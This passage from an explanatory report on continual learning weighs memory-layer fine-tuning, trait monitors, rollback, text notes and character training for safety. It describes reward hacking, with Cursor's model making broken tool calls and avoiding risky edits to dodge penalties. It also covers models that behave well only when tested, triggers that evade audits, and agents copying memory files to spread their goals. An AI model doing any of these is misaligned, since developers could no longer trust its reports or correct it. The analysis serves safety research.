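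The other is to use only prompts that make the model read the changed slots. If these are a tenth of all prompts and account for the whole rise in bad answers from 1% to 2%, the rate among them rises from 1% to 11%. Roughly 100 such prompts per version would be enough to detect that. The prompts can't be narrowed this way for LoRA, because it affects every input.

### Monitoring traits from the inside

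Generating and grading thousands of answers after every write is slow, so a developer might first look for changes in the model's internal vectors. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tests this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers found a direction, similar to a persona vector, for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average internal vector had moved along each direction.

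A statistical model fitted to other training runs then predicted how often the fine-tuned model would give misaligned answers. The team counted a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) as dangerous if its true rate of misaligned answers was above 6%. Among 468 checkpoints, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. A monitor that used only an "evil" persona vector missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64.

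The pattern of movement across the traits mattered as well as its size. The team trained the models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on good advice for the same questions. In two of the models, the good advice moved the vectors 65% and 72% as far as the dangerous advice did, yet it caused almost no misalignment. A developer who rejected every write that moved the vectors a long way would therefore reject some harmless ones.

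The monitor rarely gave an early warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged the problem before the misaligned answers crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. This is good enough to decide which writes need a full behaviour test.

The monitor also has to be fitted to the kind of training it monitors. A monitor fitted to LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when training changed every weight. The main version missed every dangerous checkpoint from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and 16% after it was fitted to that model. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

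A memory-layer developer would therefore need to fit a monitor to writes, including some deliberately harmful ones made to a copy of the model. The developer would also need to change the prompts, because if none of the 115 neutral prompts makes the model read the changed slots, the monitor will detect no movement, however harmful the write is.

### Why a clean result can be wrong

A behaviour can persist after slots that contribute to it are restored, because other slots may also produce it. Suppose two documents each teach the model to turn away customers who ask for refunds. If the developer restores the slots written from only one document, the other document's slots still produce the behaviour, so testing each document separately would suggest that neither is responsible. Lin and colleagues found that the slots shared by a fact's paraphrases and its question usually far outnumber those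 needed to learn the fact, so the same problem can occur within a single write. The frozen layers may also be able to produce a behaviour without the memory table.

It is therefore better to undo large groups of writes first. If undoing all the writes of the past month removes the behaviour, the developer can try undoing only half of them, then half of whichever half removed the behaviour, and so on. This finds a single responsible write among 1,000 in about ten rounds. If undoing either half alone doesn't remove the behaviour, each half probably contains a sufficient cause.

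Rare triggers are harder to find. If a phrase that sets off bad behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts, a random sample of 2,300 has only a 21% chance of containing it. If a test of 2,300 prompts produces no bad answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.13% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 1,300 bad answers in a million conversations.

Sparse memory fine-tuning leaves the keys fixed, which helps the developer search a large collection of text for passages that lead the model to read the changed slots. The developer can also build test prompts from the names and phrases in the source document. These methods would probably find a trigger that appears in the document itself, but they could miss one that depends on an unusual combination of words or on several writes together.

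A capable model may also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Comparing the model before and after the write does not solve this, since both versions may behave well in the test. Monitoring internal vectors depends less on the model's answers, but the trait-space team did not test deliberately hidden backdoors or models that recognise tests. Tests built from real requests that users have agreed to share would at least be harder for the model to distinguish from normal use than a standard set of questions.

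Even if the audit finds the slots behind a behaviour, those slots may not be the best place to correct it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) provides the classic evidence. The researchers used causal tracing, which disturbs a model's representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, then restores the original activity in a few layers to see where this brings back the right answer. They also tried overwriting 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, at different layers.

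Hase and colleagues found that tracing results were almost useless for choosing where to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. Tracing results were more closely related to editing success in a variant of the task that matched the tracing procedure, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better. The traced facts came from pretraining, and nobody knew for certain where the model stored them.

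*LACUNA* (2026), a test for methods that remove knowledge, avoids this uncertainty by fixing where the model will store new material before training begins. Sparse memory fine-tuning has the same advantage because the log records which slots each write changed. Undoing a logged write is therefore safer than editing whichever slots seem active when the model misbehaves. The log does not help with a disposition from pretraining that a write only made easier to trigger.

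Removing knowledge can also damage other knowledge that shares the same structure. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models trained on the same data and finds that all three removal methods tested work better in models that keep different kinds of knowledge further apart. Removal should therefore work better in a memory layer that keeps subjects in separate slots, though the benefit would be smaller if slots serve several facts at once.

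### When every write passes but the total does harm

Testing each write against the version just before it can miss a steady decline. Suppose the released model gives bad answers to 1% of prompts, and each write raises that share by 0.05 percentage points. Detecting the first rise, from 1% to 1.05%, would take about 640,000 prompts per version, so a test with 2,300 would nearly always miss it. After 20 such writes the share would reach 2%, and a comparison with the released model could detect that doubling with the same 2,300 prompts.

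Harm can also build up without any rise in bad answers. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents that improve by editing the written instructions around a fixed language model. The instructions contained four overlapping safeguards. In one environment, the safeguards were meant to stop the agent from using another person's login details, for example by recording who owned each password and checking the account after login. An acceptance gate compared each edited version of the instructions with the previous one on a batch of tasks.

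When one safeguard is enough to prevent the harm, deleting another has almost no visible effect, and So and colleagues call such a deletion "masked". New harm appeared in 1.6% of test runs after deletions that left the agent protected, compared with 42.2% after deletions that removed the protection. The gate therefore based its decision on whether the agent solved more tasks, and random variation was sometimes enough to make the shorter version look better.

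The team ran 411 loops of repeated edits under ten acceptance rules. These results cover five of the rules in the login environment, with six loops per rule. At the start, losing any one safeguard would not have exposed the agent, but losing two particular safeguards together would have.

| The gate accepts an edit if | Loops that ended unprotected | Average number of losses needed to expose the final agent | Misuse of login details with a weaker model (%) |
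|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48 |
| The same, with no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40 |
| The same, with little harm and none new in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21 |
| The agent solves more tasks and stays safe without any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4 |
| The improvement is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4 |

The third rule kept every agent safe with the original model but still let safeguards disappear. The loss became visible when the team used the same instructions with a weaker model, which relied on different safeguards. The difference was small with two stronger models.

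Requiring a significant improvement worked well here because deleting safeguards hardly helped the agent. In the other environment, a simulated clean-up of computer files, some safeguards made tasks harder, so deleting them really did improve results, and those deletions passed the test. Testing on more tasks could make this worse. At one level of added difficulty, all six loops stayed protected with batches of 20 tasks, but all six lost protection with batches of 40, because smaller gains can be confirmed with larger batches.

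So and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, freezing the safety text, kept its wording intact in all four loops where a model could otherwise edit freely. But one of the final versions gained a new tip, outside the frozen text, that advised against extra account checks. The second remedy was the fourth rule in the table, which tests the agent with each safeguard removed in turn. It preserved more protection than the ordinary harm audit but did not stop a model from weakening the wording of a safeguard.

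These experiments changed text rather than weights, and 393 of the 411 loops deleted safeguards on purpose. They show how a gate can fail, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice. In a memory-layer model, the corresponding danger is that a write weakens the model's own refusals while an output filter or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) still blocks the harm. The developer could check for this by repeating the behaviour tests with the filter off, then without the system prompt, then with groups of protected slots zeroed.

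### Rolling back and limiting the total change

A developer can easily roll back the whole table to an earlier date. Removing one old write is harder when later writes have changed the same slots. Suppose a slot's value is 4, write A raises it to 7, and write B lowers it to 6. Restoring the value from before A gives 4 but also erases B. Subtracting A's change gives 3 and keeps B's change, but B might have changed the slot differently if A had never happened. The cleanest method is to restore the table from before A and repeat the later writes.

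Rollback should also cover the optimizer's stored momentum, which could otherwise push the slots back towards the removed change. Rollback does not undo what the model did while the change was in place. If the model wrote study material or edited a company wiki while it was misbehaving, it may have learned from that text in later writes, so the log should record which sources the model helped to produce.

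A developer can limit the total change by capping how far each slot may move from its released value. Another option is to shrink all earlier changes slightly before each write:

```
largest possible change = u / (1 − λ)

u = largest change allowed in one write
λ = share of the earlier change that remains before the next write
```

If u is 1 and λ is 0.9, a slot can never move more than 10 from its released value, whereas 1,000 writes without shrinking could move it by 1,000. But shrinking also makes facts fade, and only about 10% of a change would remain after 22 further writes. A cap avoids the fading, but a slot at its limit can learn little more. Neither method limits behaviour directly, since a small change in one direction can affect behaviour more than a large change in another.

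Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that developers should test how a learning system may change over time, as well as single versions of it. They propose sandboxes in which copies of a system learn from long series of simulated interactions, some ordinary and some hostile. At regular intervals, the sandbox would pause learning and measure the system's abilities and tendencies. Developers could use the results to train monitors that predict how a deployed system will change. If its behaviour became hard to predict, a circuit-breaker would pause or roll back its learning.

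Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system fully after every update when it learns frequently and separately for each user. A memory layer that all users share and that changes once a day would be easier to test, though this proposal has not been tried in experiments. Each daily update would produce a fixed version, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a test of a fixed version stays valid until the next update.

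The results of repeated tests can be misread. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) follows an agent that converts database code and stores its experience outside the model. On a fixed set of tasks, its score rose from 0.141 to 0.155 as its memory grew to 311 entries. Until the last of the seven checkpoints after the start, the memory contained only counter-examples and no verified solutions, so the rise may not reflect learning from success. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test at the 5% level would raise about 18 a year even if the model never changed, so a circuit-breaker should require a second test on new prompts before it rolls anything back.

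Pacchiardi and colleagues see two possible obstacles to predicting how a system will behave. Small differences in what it learns might grow into large differences in behaviour. It might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the sandbox. A developer could test for the first problem by writing the same 1,000 vetted facts to several copies of a memory-layer model in different orders, then comparing how the copies behave. If any two copies diverged, that would demonstrate the problem, but if all of them behaved alike, the problem could still arise with other facts.

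## What is lost if a model may learn only facts after release?

A facts-only rule would stop a model from getting better at its work through practice, which is what many developers of continual learning want most. Lin and colleagues tested sparse memory fine-tuning on facts, but they concede that retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, already suits such tasks. They ultimately want agents to improve at coding and reasoning through experience, where retrieval is harder to apply. They also mention learning a user's preference from a single message. The rule would therefore forbid the kinds of learning for which retrieval may not be a good substitute.

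Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares an agent without lasting memory to an office worker who cannot form new memories. The worker could follow written instructions but would never learn to spot common errors, so a supervisor would have to keep adding detail. An agent without lasting memory that solved a hard problem would also have to repeat the computation next time, and might not find the solution again. But Herd points out that beliefs that change an agent's goals can enter through the same memory as useful skills, so it is difficult to block the beliefs without also blocking the skills.

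### A coding agent under the rule

Suppose a coding agent has spent three months on a company's payment software. These are some of the things it could learn, with the decisions that a strict gate would probably make:

| What the agent could learn | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The refund code is in the folder billing/refunds." | Admit | The repository, the project's store of code, confirms it |
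| "Refund tests fail if the server's clock is set to local time." | Admit | A test run can confirm it |
| "When a refund test fails, check the clock first." | Disputed | It is advice, but it follows closely from the fact above |
| Skill at finding a bug by repeatedly halving the list of recent changes | Refuse | It comes from practice, and no single claim captures it |
| "On 3 March the owner ranked reliability above speed." | Disputed | It is a true record, but its purpose is to change the agent's choices |
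| "Prefer reliability to speed." | Refuse | It is an instruction |

Little is lost when a lesson rests on a fact that someone can check. An agent that knows about the clock can probably work out that it should check the clock. More is lost with the halving method. Most coding models can already describe it, but practice adds a sense of when to use it, which test to run at each step and when to give up. A gate can't check that sense against a source because it isn't written down as a statement.

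Little is also lost by keeping the owner's priorities out of the weights, because those priorities may change next month and another team may want the opposite. In the interview for Sequoia Capital, Jessy Lin said she would like separate memories for her work and private life, and joked about an assistant that recommends bed sheets because she trained a model last week. A separate text file for each project would keep such memories apart.

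### The case for learning in weights

Lin and fellow Engram founder Dan Biderman argue that a model has to absorb knowledge before it can build on it. A model that must look up every basic fact can't get far in a chain of thought, and it can only look something up if it knows what to look for. Lin's example is a model that sees a colleague's research and recalls a related project that nobody asked about. This argument also supports storing facts in weights, so a memory layer limited to facts would keep some of the benefit. Biderman concedes that facts that change often are hard to keep current in weights.

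Biderman also claims that a trained model can answer in 100 tokens what the best general models need 100,000 tokens to work out. Biderman cites no experiment for this in the interview, and the 100,000-token figure is for a model that searches from scratch. If the answer fits in a 500-token note, an agent that reads the note uses about 600 tokens, a saving of 99.4%, compared with 99.9% for training. Training has a clearer advantage when the knowledge comes from thousands of documents and conversations and nobody could condense it into a note.

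Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has the best practical evidence that a released model can keep improving its skills. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with its coding model, turns users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. In a comparison run on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they were measured in real work rather than on a benchmark.

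The model also learned to cheat. Cursor at first discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A facts-only rule would have prevented both the cheating and the gains, since the same rewards produced them.

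Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide, because people who want to get work done will complain. This is plausible for broken code but less reassuring for flattery, which users may reward.

Learning in all the weights can also save money. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that Composer is about ten times cheaper than general coding models such as Claude Opus because all its weights are devoted to one job. This is Cursor's claim about its own product. A memory layer could not offer the same saving, because the rest of the network would stay general.

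### Notes that people can read

Subramani and colleagues favour text memories, which people can read, correct and delete. A filter can examine what the agent kept as well as what it saw. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as an important advantage. Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend human-readable memory as one of several layers of protection.

Text can hold more than facts. The coding agent could keep a page on the halving method and another on the owner's priorities, and a reviewer could approve both. A developer could therefore apply the facts-only rule to the weights alone and allow procedures and preferences as text. Much less would be lost than if the rule covered every kind of memory.

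Experiments partly support using text to teach models procedures. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, mainly on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. In one test, agents carried out linked tasks in a copy of an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Giving a 32-billion-parameter model a text playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%.

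Training the smaller model's weights on successful examples from stronger agents raised its success on the same tasks from zero to 40.0%. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the models differed and only the smaller one learned from stronger agents. With ten steps, even the trained model succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

Text memories can also lose what they have learned. In another test, the 8-billion-parameter model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. A method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only one of the eight methods finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. That method trained the weights while pulling the model towards its own earlier answers.

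This comparison probably understates what text can do, since the system carried a single prompt from one subject to the next. A developer could keep a separate note for each subject and restore an old version if a new one turned out worse.

Facts were not easy to store in weights either. The researchers tested the model on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and on facts that had stayed the same. The method that did best on the three subjects lowered the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. The rewritten prompt lowered it from 0.32 to 0.26 and gave the highest score on changed facts. The study did not include sparse memory fine-tuning, which might have protected the unchanged facts better.

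A model can also learn through text and weights together. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a system that keeps adapting its prompt while reinforcement learning changes the weights. Its average score on three tasks was 7.4 percentage points higher than with reinforcement learning alone. All the methods remembered the earlier task HoVer about equally well, so the advantage probably came from learning new tasks better rather than from forgetting less.

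Readable notes also have risks. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent could copy its memory files to start new agents with the same goals, without stealing any weights. An agent with months of notes is also harder to test, because testers would have to invent a believable history of the same length or repeatedly test the agent in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that stored notes can influence which notes the agent retrieves next, so a bad habit could reinforce itself.

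### Releasing tested snapshots

A developer could let a model learn freely inside the company and release only fixed copies that have passed a full set of tests. The coding agent could then learn the halving method in its weights, and customers would still use only tested versions. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that companies will release these copies about as often as they can test them. Most of the risk would then be inside the company, where the untested version runs.

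Cursor's system already works partly in this way. Its whole cycle, from collecting data to releasing a new version, takes about five hours. However, Jackson and colleagues describe tests for a loss of quality and don't mention tests of honesty or refusals, so five hours is a poor guide to how long a full safety test would take.

Testing many changes together takes much less work than testing each one. If a developer made 100 writes a day and tested each with 2,300 prompts, the tests would need 230,000 prompts. Testing one daily snapshot would need 2,300, though if it failed, the developer would still have to find out which change was responsible. Releasing changes in batches also delays them. With weekly releases, the average delay would be three and a half days, plus the time for testing. A snapshot also gives everyone the same model, so it does not suit one owner's priorities.

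### Teaching skills and repeating character training

Another option is to let the model learn skills in its weights and repeat character training before each release. The usual recipe starts with a constitution, a document that sets out the values the model should have. *A list of research directions in character training* describes two stages:

1. A stronger model answers prompts with the constitution in front of it, and the developer trains the target model to prefer answers of that kind.
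2. The target model answers questions about its values, and two copies of it discuss the constitution for ten turns. The developer then trains the model on these transcripts.

This approach would let the coding agent improve its debugging, which a facts-only rule would not. It would also let the developer correct bad behaviour soon after it appears. If Composer started to avoid risky edits again, the next round of training could include examples of when to make them. A facts-only rule would allow this correction only if it made an exception for the developer's own material.

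Character training can be cheap for a small model. *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, a replication with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, puts the cost at about $8 to $10 per run, so a daily run would cost roughly $2,900 to $3,650 a year. Testing would add to that, and a large model would cost far more. In the replication, the share of hostile tests that made the model drop its character fell from 65% to 35%, an improvement that still leaves a high failure rate.

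It is less clear whether repeated character training would work. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the subject as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026. The replication taught characters to a fixed model and did not test whether they lasted through months of further skill training. Jose and Stastny's results also suggest that such training may change a model's words more than its behaviour.

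### Does open-ended learning need new weights?

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the strongest argument for changing weights. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. He argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years a 15-year-old spends becoming a leading expert, because the notes would make little sense to someone who had not yet learned the subject.

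Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a developer trains a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then puts several textbooks on the subject in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve hard new problems or extend the field. To understand an eigenvector, it must first understand matrices and how to multiply them, and it has to make sense of this whole chain of ideas again for each new token, within a fixed number of layers. Writing out its reasoning would not help, because those words would be as hard to understand as the textbooks.

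A commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that a model could work out one idea, write an explanation that suits its own early layers, and build on that explanation when it produces later tokens. Further training could teach it to write better ones. Byrnes replies that good textbooks already contain such explanations. They disagree about whether any text could make a truly new idea usable that quickly, and Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment.

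If Byrnes is right, text memories would limit an AI system meant to invent new fields of science. The coding agent would lose much less, since its work mostly combines ideas it learned before release. Byrnes doubts that language models can learn in this open-ended way at all, and says only that if they can, their weights must change. The argument therefore doesn't show that full weight updates would be enough.

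A facts-only rule might allow part of what Byrnes has in mind. A linear algebra textbook consists largely of definitions and theorems that a gate could check, so a memory-layer model could in principle learn the field from it. It is unknown whether changing slot values alone would give the model real command of the subject. The rule would hinder a model more if it were inventing the field, because no trusted source could yet confirm its ideas.

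### How the options compare

The entries in this table are judgements, except for the figures and the two entries that name a source.

| Approach | What the model can learn | Can people read it? | How easily can they undo it? | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted facts in memory slots | Facts, and perhaps links between them | Only the source text in the log | Easily at first, less so once later writes overlap | A gate for every write, plus tests of behaviour |
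| Text notes | Facts, preferences and procedures that someone can write down | Yes | Very easily, by deleting the note | Low for each note, high for months of notes |
| Tested snapshots | Facts and skills that all users share | No | Easily, by returning to the last version | A full set of tests per release; Cursor's narrower cycle takes about 5 hours |
| Skills in weights with character training | Skills, habits and values | No | Only by giving up everything learned since an earlier version | $8 to $10 of training for a small model, plus tests |
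| Constant updates to all weights | The most, perhaps including new ideas | No | As above, but with many more versions to keep | Infeasible after every update if the model learns separately for each user, according to Pacchiardi and colleagues |

These approaches can be combined. The coding agent could sensibly keep the owner's priorities and the advice about the clock in text. If many teams benefited from better debugging, the developer could train that skill into the next snapshot, along with character training. The agent could find the folder for the refund code by searching the repository, which is always up to date.

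That leaves a fairly small role for vetted facts in a memory layer. They would be most useful when there are many of them, they rarely change, and the model has to recall them without knowing to look them up. For example, an agent that remembers which systems depend on the refund code might notice that a change to that code would break one of them.

A developer could test this advantage by giving two copies of an agent the same vetted facts, one in memory slots and the other in searchable notes, and then setting both copies tasks that depend on those facts without mentioning them. Lin and colleagues compared their method with other kinds of training but not with retrieval, so it is still unclear whether slots would do better than notes. If they didn't, notes would be the better choice, since people can check and delete them more easily.
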